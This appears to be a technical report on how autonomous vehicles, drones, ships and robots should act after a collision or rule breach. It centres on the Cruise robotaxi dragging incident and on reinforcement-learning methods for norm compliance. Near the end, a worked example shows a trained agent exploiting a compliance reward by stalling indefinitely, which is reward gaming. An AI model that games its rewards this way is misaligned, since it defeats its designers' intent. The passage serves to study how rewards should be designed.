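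The robotaxi sent a three-second video of the collision to the contractors in Arizona, who connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. The responders had to ask over the car's voice link for someone to immobilise it so that they could free the woman safely. Cruise's staff first classed the collision as minor and upgraded it two hours later.

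By the next morning, at least 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging. Reporters saw a version of the video that ended before the dragging began. Cruise planned to show government officials the full video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging. San Francisco's emergency services noticed the dragging and asked questions, but they had no power over Cruise's permits. At a meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, technical problems kept that part of the video from playing.

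The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, got an even less complete account. In a declaration filed by CPUC (2023), a staff member states that Cruise's representative said the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The representative did not mention that it had moved again.

Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on 3 October. But according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the written report Cruise filed later that day left out the dragging, as did a second report eight days later. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after California had suspended the company's driverless permits.

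The penalties were for what Cruise failed to disclose:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of driverless permits | In part, not disclosing the dragging at a meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false record intended to influence a federal investigation |

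The commission fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each day, Claims Journal (2024) reports. Cruise had originally offered $75,000, according to a CPUC ruling. The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement's terms within three years. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) lists those terms, which include a safety compliance programme and annual reports. The woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million, far more than all the fines together.

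The account of who knew what relies heavily on Quinn Emanuel's review. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. The review is still highly critical of Cruise's leaders, and the regulators' documents confirm Cruise's main omissions.

### When the car may move

Suppose that moving the car does 100 units of harm if someone is trapped underneath and none otherwise, while staying put costs 1 unit in delay and danger to other traffic. The numbers are invented, but they show how cautious the rule should be. With p for the chance that someone is trapped:

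> expected harm from moving = 100 × p
>
> harm from staying = 1
>
> move only if 100 × p < 1, so p < 1%

The car should therefore stay put even if there is only a 2% chance that someone is underneath. More generally, it should move only if this probability, p, is less than the harm of staying divided by the harm of moving with someone trapped.

A single fairly reliable check may not bring the chance that someone is trapped below 1%. Suppose the car has hit something that could be a person, and that someone is trapped in 100 out of 1,000 such crashes. A sensor check is right 90% of the time, whether or not someone is trapped. It wrongly reports "clear" in 10 of the 100 crashes with a trapped person and correctly reports "clear" in 810 of the other 900. Someone is therefore trapped in 10 of the 820 crashes where the check reports "clear". That is 1.2%, which is still above 1%, so the car should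 not move.

| Chance before any check | After one "clear" | After two independent "clears" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.14% |
| 2% | 0.23% | 0.03% |

The last column applies only if the checks fail independently. Two programs that rely on the same tracking data will tend to make the same mistake when a pedestrian is missing from that data. A camera check for legs beside the wheels would have been a better second check for the Cruise car than another analysis of its tracking data.

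The car can also wait briefly before deciding whether to move. Suppose the 1 unit is the harm from blocking the lane for ten minutes. Waiting ten seconds for a remote operator to look does only a sixtieth of that harm. If the operator would notice anyone trapped, moving at once is better only when p is below about 0.017%. The Cruise car moved after a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that it should have waited for remote confirmation, and on these numbers he is clearly right.

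### Stopping at once or reaching a safer place

Cruise's pull-over was meant to reach a minimal risk condition. The name is misleading because the stop only has to reduce crash risk, not be the least risky option available. Pulling over is often a good response to a failing sensor. After an impact, though, the main danger may be to someone under or beside the car, and moving the car somewhere safer for traffic may be much worse for that person.

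Cities and regulators have good reasons to want robotaxis out of the way. Before the crash, San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have led Cruise to program its cars to pull over immediately, although the public version of the investigation doesn't confirm it.

Regulators have since put more pressure on companies to keep their cars out of emergency responders' way. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head told companies in July 2026 to fix a "clear pattern" of problems. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new Texas regulations, which follow cases of robotaxis blocking first responders, will require licences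 and emergency response plans. A company could respond by making its cars move sooner after any incident, which would bring back the danger that the Cruise crash exposed.

The same calculation can take account of the location. If moving with someone trapped still does 100 units of harm:

| Situation | Cost of staying | Move only if the chance that someone is trapped is below |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet city street | 1 | 1% |
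| Fast road at night | 20 | 20% |
| Railway crossing with a train coming | 150 | No limit: always move |

The last row is realistic. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes a car stranded at a crossing in November 2026 as a train approached. The car reversed through the lowered barrier to get clear. There had been no collision, and damaging a barrier was plainly better than waiting for the train.

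On a fast road, the table's 20% threshold may seem too high, since it lets the car risk dragging one person to protect others. The company can often make it safer for the car to stay still by using hazard lights, calling the police quickly and warning nearby vehicles. If these steps cut the harm from staying from 20 units to 5, the threshold falls to 5%.

### A post-collision sequence

The legal duties and the failures in the Cruise crash suggest the following sequence:

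1. Detect any contact. If the software cannot identify what the car hit, or has just lost track of someone nearby, it should assume that the car hit a person.
2. Brake to a stop and hold still, with automatic pull-over switched off.
3. Check around and beneath the car. The remote operator should see video from before and after the impact, because the person may no longer be visible.
4. Call the emergency services without waiting for a bystander to do it, and open a voice link to people at the scene.
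5. Warn traffic with hazard lights, and ask the police to close the lane if necessary.
6. Save the data from before the impact until someone takes charge of the vehicle.
7. Hand over to the emergency services, and give them a simple way to immobilise the car.
8. Move only when an operator or responder who has checked for people releases the car.

Steps 3 to 6 can run at the same time. What happens next depends on what the checks find:

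| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Only property damage, and independent checks rule out a trapped person | The operator may release the car to pull over |
| Someone may be under or against the car | Stay until responders release it, even if it blocks the road |
| An injured person is lying clear of the car | Stay, and let responders decide whether it should move |
| The connection to the operator fails | Stay, and call the emergency services automatically |
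| Staying is an immediate danger, such as a fire or an approaching train | Compare the two harms, and if moving is better, go only as far as necessary |

Handing the car over to emergency crews is hard because they do not bring extra people to drive vehicles away, as NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, observed in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The company therefore needs staff who can move the car remotely or get to it quickly. After the Cruise crash, the company's local contractors took between 10 and 45 minutes to arrive. NHTSA also plans to define driving skills that automated vehicles must have, with tests for each. Staying still after hitting a person would be a good skill to include, because a tester can check it with a dummy.

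### Putting the sequence into a formal rule

A temporal-logic version of steps 2 and 8 could be:

> always (the car has stopped after possible contact with a person → it stays still, weak until someone releases it)

"Weak until" allows for a release that never comes. The trigger includes possible contact, so possible contact with an unidentified object is enough to activate the rule. In a rulebook, this rule must rank above the rule against blocking the road, or the car will drive off to clear the lane. The exception for fires and trains needs its own higher-ranked rule.

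Published formalisations of traffic rules offer little to build on. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* explicitly leaves out "necessary post-accident actions including clearing". Later work by Maierhofer and colleagues on German motorway rules, and by Bhuiyan and colleagues on Queensland's overtaking rules, concerns vehicles that are still driving. The UK Highway Code, which Collenette and colleagues encoded, includes instructions for drivers to stop and give their details after a collision, but if a car reported a side impact, their adviser would base its advice on that report. None of this work covers how a car should establish that nobody is trapped before it moves.

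### What the recorder should keep

Ordinary cars have event data recorders, which the European Union has required in all new cars since July 2024. These typically store data from about five seconds before a crash to a fraction of a second after it. In the Cruise crash, the dragging began 1.83 seconds after the impact, so such a recorder might not have recorded any of it. The first two video clips the car sent to the contractors also ended before the dragging.

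Rules for automated vehicles require more. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to keep a time-stamped log of events, including detected collisions and the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre. In the Cruise crash, such a log would have shown a collision followed almost immediately by a pull-over, which should make an investigator suspicious. German law requires the vehicle's keeper to store data on accidents and near-accidents, including position, speed and commands from outside the vehicle.

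An engineer investigating a post-collision rule also needs to know how the software classified the impact, which sensor data it used and which response it chose. The recorder should therefore keep the classification and any later changes to it. Otherwise the engineer may be able to tell from the log that the car pulled over, but not why.

### Crash reports in December 2026

In the United States, companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA if an automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through the end of the crash. NHTSA issued the current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in April 2025. They took effect that June and remain in force until April 2028.

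| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a tow-away | Five days after the company learns of it |
| A less serious crash with more than $1,000 of likely property damage, and some with less | The 15th of the following month |
| Important new information about a reported crash, including the written account | Within a month |

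The company counts as having learned of a crash even if its only source is a news story it has not verified. It can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

At the time, Cruise had one day to file its first report and ten days to file an update. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, though the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA also found that most companies contact it directly after serious crashes. Cruise did so but left out the dragging, so direct contact cannot replace a complete written report. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* call mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work.

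A five-day deadline gives a company time to examine the full recording before it files, so it has one less excuse for an incomplete account. The company must still give details on the form from before, during and after the crash, so it would have to report the dragging. But the written account is one of three items that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential. If NHTSA agrees, the public may learn that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian but not what the vehicle did next.

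## Drones, ships and service robots after a broken rule

Road traffic codes contain many prohibitions but few instructions for a driver who has just broken one. Rules for drones, ships and industrial robots do specify what should happen when a drone leaves its planned area, when another ship fails to give way, and before a stopped robot may move again.

### The layers around a drone flight

In Europe, operators planning drone flights of more than minimal risk often have to complete a Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The method is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by the EU's aviation safety agency. It divides the space around a flight into layers:

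| Layer | What it is | What should happen there |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | The space for the planned flight | Normal procedures |
| Contingency volume | A margin around the flight geography | Contingency procedures: return to the flight geography or land safely |
| Ground risk buffer | The ground around the contingency volume | Emergency procedures: regain control, or limit the danger until the flight ends |
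| Adjacent area | The ground beyond the buffer | The drone should never get this far |

A drone in the contingency volume is in an "abnormal situation", but its crew is still considered in control. If it flies beyond that volume, the operation is considered out of control, and the crew should start emergency procedures immediately. EASA slides give flying home, taking manual control and landing at a site chosen in advance as examples of contingency procedures, and landing at once and deliberately ending the flight as examples of emergency procedures. Britain uses the same layers, and the UK CAA's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* requires crews to start contingency procedures when the drone enters the contingency volume.

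This resembles the compensation operator in defeasible deontic logic, where each failure brings the next duty into force. But the crew can skip stages. If the drone loses propulsion inside the flight geography, they can start emergency procedures immediately.

EASA works through the example of a multirotor drone, 1.5 metres across, flying at 10 m/s and up to 100 metres high. The contingency volume has to be wide enough for the drone to stop:

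| Allowance | Distance |
|---|---|
| Satellite positioning error | 3 m |
| Error in holding position | 3 m |
| Map error | 1 m |
| Distance flown while the pilot reacts (1 second) | 10 m |
| Distance needed to stop and hover | 5.1 m |
| **Width of the contingency volume** | **22.1 m** |

A drone that tilts by 45 degrees to brake has a stopping distance equal to the square of its speed divided by twice the acceleration due to gravity. A similar calculation gives a height of 113.1 metres for the top of the volume.

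Suppose the drone flies out of its planned area. If the pilot reacts after a second, the drone stops about 15 metres past the boundary and can fly back. If the drone does not respond, it reaches the edge of the contingency volume after about 2.2 seconds, and the crew cuts the power. It then takes 4.8 seconds to fall 113.1 metres and travels another 48 metres horizontally. With half the drone's width added, the ground risk buffer has to be 48.8 metres wide. A simpler rule, also permitted, makes the buffer about as wide as the drone's height above the ground, or 113.9 metres.

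Cutting the power alone is a poor emergency procedure for some aircraft. In EASA's example, a fixed-wing drone flying at 30 m/s could glide almost 3 kilometres with its motor off. If the crew also sets the control surfaces so that the drone cannot glide, the safety buffer it needs shrinks to 151 metres.

In this method, the drone operator chooses the response first and then leaves enough room for it. On roads, by contrast, the lane markings are already there, so the developer has to fit a recovery into whatever space remains. The drone method also allows for occasional loss of control, and limits how often it may happen according to the risk to people below and to other aircraft. The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

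A developer could apply the same idea to a car within its lane, since a car cannot have an empty 22-metre strip beside the lane. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, it reaches the line in 1.5 seconds. The developer could allow 0.25 metres of drift as normal variation and start a correction when the car drifts further, which leaves one second before it crosses the line.

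### When another ship fails to give way

The international collision regulations, known as COLREGs, often give two ships different duties. When two power-driven ships are on crossing courses, the one with the other on its right must give way. The other, called the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed so that its movements are predictable. Rule 17, which North of England P&I Association's *Rule 17* (2016) reproduces, covers what happens if the first ship does not give way:

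| Situation | What the stand-on vessel does |
|---|---|
| The other ship is required to keep clear | It must keep its course and speed |
| It becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action | It may manoeuvre to avoid a collision |
| The ships are so close that the other ship can no longer avoid a collision alone | It must take the action that will best help to avoid one |

The middle stage was added later. An older version of the rule, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Defensive Seamanship*, went straight from holding course to the duty to act at the last moment. A captain who could see that the other ship was not responding had no explicit permission to act early.

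Under the US version for inland waters, reprinted in FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel*, a stand-on vessel that acts early in a crossing should also avoid turning left for a ship on its left if possible, because that ship may belatedly turn right and the two would then turn towards each other. The give-way vessel must still keep out of the way even after the stand-on vessel has started to act.

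Rule 2 covers emergencies more generally. In the text reprinted by NOAA, the US nautical charting agency, it requires sailors to take account of special circumstances that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. This counts as an exception in this report, because the regulations themselves allow the departure. A German driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a crash has to rely on a general defence of necessity instead. Under Rule 2, following the other rules also does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution required by ordinary seamanship, much as Dutch drivers can break the law by following a detailed rule into danger.

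Road codes tend to rely on a broad duty of care rather than set out these stages for a driver who has the right of way. This leaves the developer of an automated car to decide when holding its course stops being helpful. Rule 17 would be a good model for a car already crossing a junction when another driver fails to yield.

### Putting the last-moment duty into logic

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote these duties in temporal logic and used them to control a simulated container ship. Slightly simplified, the two rules that matter here are:

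> emergency: always (there is an emergency → (emergency manoeuvre until the emergency is resolved))
>
> stand-on: always (the ship must stand on → (no turning until it no longer has to stand on))

The emergency rule has the highest priority, followed by the rules for giving way and then the stand-on rule. A ship that turns in an emergency therefore does not violate its duty to hold course.

To detect an emergency, the program calculates every position that the other ship could reach in the next three minutes, given limits on its speed and acceleration. Under these limits, the other ship could end up as much as 730 metres to one side of its current course. The situation counts as an emergency if the ego ship, by holding its course, would overlap with any of these positions.

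This trigger differs from the legal one:

> Krasowski and Althoff: *some* possible movement of the other ship leads to a collision
>
> Rule 17, last stage: *every* possible movement of the other ship leads to a collision, unless the stand-on vessel acts

The program can therefore require the stand-on vessel to manoeuvre while the other ship could still avoid the collision alone, when the law at most permits the stand-on vessel to act. Until the trigger, the program allows the vessel only to keep its course and speed, so it leaves out the optional middle stage of Rule 17. The early trigger makes this omission less dangerous, but it can also make the vessel turn away from a ship that was about to give way.

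The emergency manoeuvre depends on where the other ship is. Normally the ego ship steers behind the other's stern. If the other ship is approaching almost head-on, this could make matters worse, so the ego ship first turns 90 degrees. If the other ship is far enough behind, accelerating briefly may be enough.

The emergency is meant to end when the other ship is behind, moving away, and more than two ship lengths (350 metres) distant. The printed formula instead requires the distance to be 350 metres or less. A ship that followed it literally would have to continue its emergency manoeuvre after the other had moved safely away.

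Krasowski and Althoff created 2,000 dangerous encounters and kept 30% of them for testing. They trained ten versions of each of three controllers:

| Controller | Reached its destination | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the collision rules | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Rewarded for following the rules | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Allowed only verified actions | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

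The third controller also avoided all collisions in 49 encounters taken from recorded traffic off the US coast. But the other two collided in only 2 of 490 runs (0.41%), so this test provides little extra evidence. Adding the checks to the first two controllers after training also prevented every collision, but in the constructed encounters those ships then reached their destinations less than half the time.

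Krasowski and Althoff observed no collisions in their experiments, but they did not prove that the emergency manoeuvre always prevents them. The regulations do not define how to minimise risk in the last moments, so there was no formal standard against which to verify the manoeuvre. In the constructed encounters, the other ship kept an almost constant course and speed. This fairly tests the response to a ship that never gives way, but not to one that gives way late or turns in the wrong direction. The results also do not separate encounters in which the ego ship had to stand on from those in which it had to give way.

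A third ship can make the rules impossible to follow. An autonomous ship may have to hold its course for one ship and turn for another, and the regulations do not rank these duties. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) compares the options by calculating separate violation scores for each nearby ship, covering collision, failure to give way and failure to stand on. The collision score is the highest relative speed at impact, so a planner can choose a slower impact when it cannot avoid a collision.

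Other recent work covers less of the problem. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) focuses on encounters where the autonomous ship must give way, so it does not test the ship's response when another vessel fails to give way. *Staying on Spec* (2026) applies real-time monitoring to these rules when the ship's information is uncertain.

### A fallback state with a way out

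The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has also adopted a code for autonomous ships. The code applies to cargo ships from 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

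The code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), requires each ship to have an "operational envelope", which describes the conditions in which it can operate safely. A fault in one system does not necessarily take the ship outside this envelope. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the designers defined in advance. They should also define how the ship enters and recovers from that state, and both steps should be testable. During the fallback, the ship should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment.

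A minimal risk condition for a car is similar, but designers often concentrate on reaching it. They also need to define what the car does next, because Cruise's robotaxi dragged the pedestrian only after it had first stopped.

### Protective stops and restarts

Industrial robots have had to handle restarts for decades. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for them, was last revised in 2025. It distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers and must reset by hand, from a protective stop, which is usually automatic. A protective stop may occur, for example, when someone walks through a light beam around the robot's work area. The controller keeps its place in the program so that work can resume.

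In a fenced work area, resetting the safety device alone should not start the robot. Someone first has to check that nobody is inside, normally from a position outside with a clear view, and then give a separate start command. Otherwise, the robot could start moving as soon as the light beam is clear again, even if the person who broke it is standing next to the arm.

A robot that shares its space with people may restart automatically if its sensors can confirm that they have moved far enough away. The required distance has to cover the movement of both the person and the robot until the robot has stopped:

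> distance = person's movement + robot's movement before braking + robot's movement while braking + safety margins

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres, and the arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. The system must therefore begin to react when they are 0.89 metres apart, plus margins for sensor errors and the person's reach.

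Whether an automatic restart is safe depends on what the sensors can detect. A scanner that covers the whole floor can confirm that the area is empty, but a single beam at the entrance cannot. Similarly, the Cruise car's sensors could not confirm that nobody was underneath it. Traffic codes require drivers to stop after a collision but include no equivalent check before restarting, because drivers are expected to look.

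Stopping is not always safe for service robots. A delivery robot that stops in a hospital doorway may block a trolley, and a robot lifting a patient cannot safely freeze or release its grip. These robots need a fallback suited to their task, such as lowering the patient onto the bed before stopping.

### Whether apologies restore trust

Service robots also break norms without endangering anyone, for example by delivering a parcel to the wrong room. Researchers have tested whether an apology, an explanation or a promise restores people's trust afterwards.

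*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured the same participants' trust at several points during construction-style tasks. Trust rose after the robot succeeded and fell after a scripted failure. It rose more and fell less when the robot was delivering something than when it was giving information. The robot then apologised using its face and voice, which restored some trust. The apology improved how people felt about the robot's communication more than it improved their belief that the robot could do the job.

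The apology worked better after a failed delivery than after a mistake in giving information. Participants aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it longer. Because the same people went through every stage in order, some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time. A comparison group whose robot did not apologise would help separate the effect of the apology from that of time.

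*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which robots that took the blame in their apology regained more trust than robots that denied responsibility. Denial sometimes did worse than no response.

The evidence conflicts more on repeated failures. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), Esterwood and Robert found that apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trustworthiness fully after three violations, while Tsumura and Yamada found that empathic behaviour helped to repair trust over a series of tasks. Both results can be true, because a strategy may help without restoring trust completely. *When Robots Say No* (2025) also points out that Esterwood and Robert's robot kept making mistakes, so people may not have had time to regain trust between mistakes.

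Promises are risky for the same reason. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes a study in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it used simpler repair strategies. A robot should therefore promise not to repeat a mistake only after someone has fixed the cause.

Timing may also matter. *When Robots Say No* describes a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building when it had tried to repair trust after its violation than when it had tried during it. In the paper's own experiment, the robot therefore explains itself during the violation. A car could similarly tell its passengers why it is crossing a solid line while it does so.

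It is harder to tell whether a robot regains trust through words or through corrective action. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares short explanations, long explanations, denials, and apologies combined with promises. One of its short explanations is that the robot mixed up the room numbers. One of the long ones is that a smudge on the camera caused the error, a staff member has cleaned the lens, and the problem will not happen again. The long version adds a repair and a promise to the explanation. If people trust that robot more, the reason could be the clean lens rather than the extra detail. A better test would vary the explanation and the repair separately.

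Some indirect evidence supports fixing the problem. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* reports a meta-analysis in which trust correlated more strongly with a robot's reliability (0.60) than with its communication (0.45). These figures fit the finding that an apology does little for people's belief in a robot's competence, although they do not come from repair experiments. The construction-task study similarly recommends that a robot respond to errors by checking its work, asking a person for confirmation or switching to a safer fallback.

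### Whether an apology discharges a duty

A robot can regain someone's trust without fulfilling its duty to them. Suppose a hospital robot takes medicine to the wrong room and apologises to the patient who is still waiting for it. The patient may trust the robot again, but the robot still has a duty to deliver the medicine. The apology may even do harm if it makes the patient less likely to call a nurse.

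The reparational norm determines what counts as a repair. If the norm requires an apology, as it does for someone who has hurt a friend, apologising fulfils that norm but not any separate duty to pay for treatment. In Mellema and Dignum's litter example, a robot that drops a wrapper, apologises and drives away would still trigger the fine, because it has not picked the wrapper up.

Some harm cannot be undone. If a robot reads out a patient's diagnosis in front of visitors, it cannot make them forget. An apology may then be the main thing still owed to the patient, although the hospital should also stop the robot from doing it again. A recorded message from the robot would probably not be enough, because the robot cannot accept responsibility or pay compensation, so someone from the hospital should apologise as well.

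A specification should therefore list the apology and the corrective action as separate duties, each with its own condition for completion:

> wrong delivery → tell the patient and apologise
>
> wrong delivery → retrieve the medicine and deliver it to the right room, or call a nurse if the robot cannot

If the delay could harm the patient, the robot should start with the second duty. Apologizing should never cancel that duty, however well the apology restores trust.

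## Training agents that act well after a violation

A planner with a rulebook compares plans while the car is driving. A reinforcement-learning agent works out its policy beforehand by trial and error, so its training has to cover what to do after a breach. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that can be negative, and it learns to maximise the total it expects. Later rewards usually count for less:

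> total = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after that + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward or penalty ten steps in the future counts for about 35% of its full value.

Researchers at TU Wien have tried several training methods on the travelling merchant, the game character who carries wood and ore to market past bandits. Under its "pacifist" norms, the merchant must stay out of dangerous places and, if bandits attack it in one, negotiate by handing over its goods, even though fighting would be more profitable.

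### A theorem prover that filters actions

The normative supervisor filters the merchant's actions at each step, using a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to work out which duties apply. If every action is forbidden, it allows those that conflict with the fewest rules. A merchant under attack has already broken the ban on dangerous places, but fighting would also break the duty to negotiate, so the supervisor makes the merchant hand over its goods.

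Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, explains the drawback of adding such a filter after training. Suppose a car learned its routes without any rules, and one route leads down a one-way street to a private road. When the car gets there, the filter can only let it trespass or reverse illegally. A car that had learned with the rules would have taken another route.

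Norm-guided learning therefore uses the supervisor during training. The agent receives a penalty whenever its action violates the norms. It prioritizes avoiding these penalties over profit, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

This worked for avoiding violations but failed on the reparational norm. Once the merchant was in a dangerous place, it was breaking the ban whether it fought or surrendered, so the penalty was the same. It fought because fighting was more profitable.

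### Counting violations

Neufeld's remedy is to count how many norms each action breaks. The trained agent then applies three criteria in order:

1. Minimise the expected number of steps that contain a violation, with later steps discounted.
2. Among the remaining actions, choose those that break the fewest norms now.
3. Among those, choose the most profitable.

The merchant now surrenders because fighting breaks two norms and surrendering breaks one. In a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant also chose to enter the second one because the way around it led through two more.

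Discounting can undo this foresight. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, violations 5 and 10 steps away count as 0.59 and 0.35. Together they count as 0.94, which is less than one violation now, so an agent would avoid the immediate violation and commit two later.

The order of the criteria causes another problem, because the first one counts steps and ignores how many norms each step breaks. Suppose a car has unlawfully crossed a line and can either wait three steps for a safe gap or cut in immediately, breaking a second rule for one step. The penalty is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for waiting and 1 for cutting in, so the car cuts in without comparing the number of norms broken.

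Running a theorem prover at every step is also slow. Neufeld avoids this by calculating the number of violations for every combination of relevant facts and actions in advance. Building that table took about half a second, and using it cut the time for 3,000 training games from 4.5 seconds to 0.02. But the table doubles in size with each additional fact. The five Queensland rules for passing a long vehicle contain 38 atoms, which gives up to 275 billion combinations, though many could never occur. The supervisor's logic also cannot express deadlines.

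### Why rewarding compliance backfires

Restraining bolts, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, can express deadlines and need no theorem prover. A bolt pairs each temporal-logic formula with a reward. An automaton tracks whether the agent's behaviour satisfies the formula, and the agent can observe the automaton's state, which gives it a record of relevant past events.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, shows how the obvious use of a restraining bolt, rewarding compliance, goes wrong. In its example, a merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree further along the road. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting each item and 100 for each at the market. A norm forbids taking wood, and the merchant earns a reward r at every step when it is not breaking that norm.

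Taking the wood forfeits r once. It brings in 50 points at the same moment and 100 points six steps later, which are worth 53.1 after discounting. To deter the merchant, the reward must satisfy:

> r > 50 + 53.1 = 103.1

However, the merchant can also stay where it is and keep trying in vain to escape the bandits. After 15 attempts the game ends and it loses 50 points, but by then it has collected r five more times than it would have on the way to market. To make the journey worthwhile, r must be below 60.0. No reward meets both conditions. The table gives the total discounted score for each behaviour:

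| Reward or penalty | Obeys and goes to market | Takes the wood too | Stays with the bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 50 per compliant step | 401 | **436** | 387 |
| Reward of 80 per compliant step | 596 | 612 | **625** |
| Reward of 110 per compliant step | 792 | 787 | **863** |
| Penalty of 110 per violation | **75** | 71 | −10 |

The last row shows the solution that Neufeld and colleagues propose. They reverse the bolt so that it penalizes violations instead of rewarding compliance. The penalty still has to exceed 103.1, but it has no upper limit in this example because staying with the bandits is no longer rewarded.

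The penalty needed to deter a violation depends on how much the agent can gain from it. If each item sold for 200 points at the market, the penalty for taking wood would have to exceed 156.3. Similarly, a fixed penalty for crossing a solid line could deter a car on a quiet day but fail when the delay behind the van reduces its reward more.

### Separate penalties and repeated breaches

With inverted bolts, each norm has its own formula and its own penalty. This avoids the problem with a single temporal-logic formula, in which the ban makes the reparational norm redundant. For the pacifist merchant, Neufeld and colleagues chose these penalties by trial and error:

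> in a dangerous place → −5
>
> in a dangerous place, under attack and not handing over goods → −120

The merchant has to cross one dangerous area, where it loses 5 points and hands over its goods to avoid losing another 120. Later it goes around a second dangerous area, although the route through would be more lucrative.

It does so only because the automaton resets after each violation. Otherwise it would keep reporting the first one. Suppose that ten steps remain on either route. Ignoring discounting, the penalties for being in danger are:

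| | Through the second area | Round it |
|---|---|---|
| Without resetting | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| With resetting, if one step is in danger | 5 | 0 |

Without resetting, the penalty under the ban is the same on both routes, so the ban gives the merchant no reason to avoid the second danger. The merchant may then choose the route with that danger because it has better resources.

Resetting also makes the total penalty grow with the length of a breach, since the merchant incurs another penalty for each step it spends in danger. A car would likewise incur penalties for as long as it stayed across the line.

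Bolts can also handle exceptions by adding a reward that cancels the penalty. In one test, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it had no wood yet, and it took wood exactly once. In another test, a 50-point penalty for reaching the market after sunset made it choose a shorter, less profitable route.

However, cancelling a penalty does not cancel a reparational norm. The merchant must surrender whenever it is in danger, whether or not being there was a violation, so a designer who adds an exception to the ban must also add it to the duty to surrender.

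### Computing the penalties

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) replaces trial and error with an algorithm for setting penalties. MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to balance several rewards. The designer ranks the norms. The algorithm works out which policies could be best under some set of penalties, picks the one that respects the ranking, and finds the smallest penalties that make the agent prefer it.

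For the pacifist merchant, the resulting penalties were 2.9 points for being in danger and 67.7 for not surrendering. The hand-chosen penalties were over 70% higher than necessary but led to the same behaviour.

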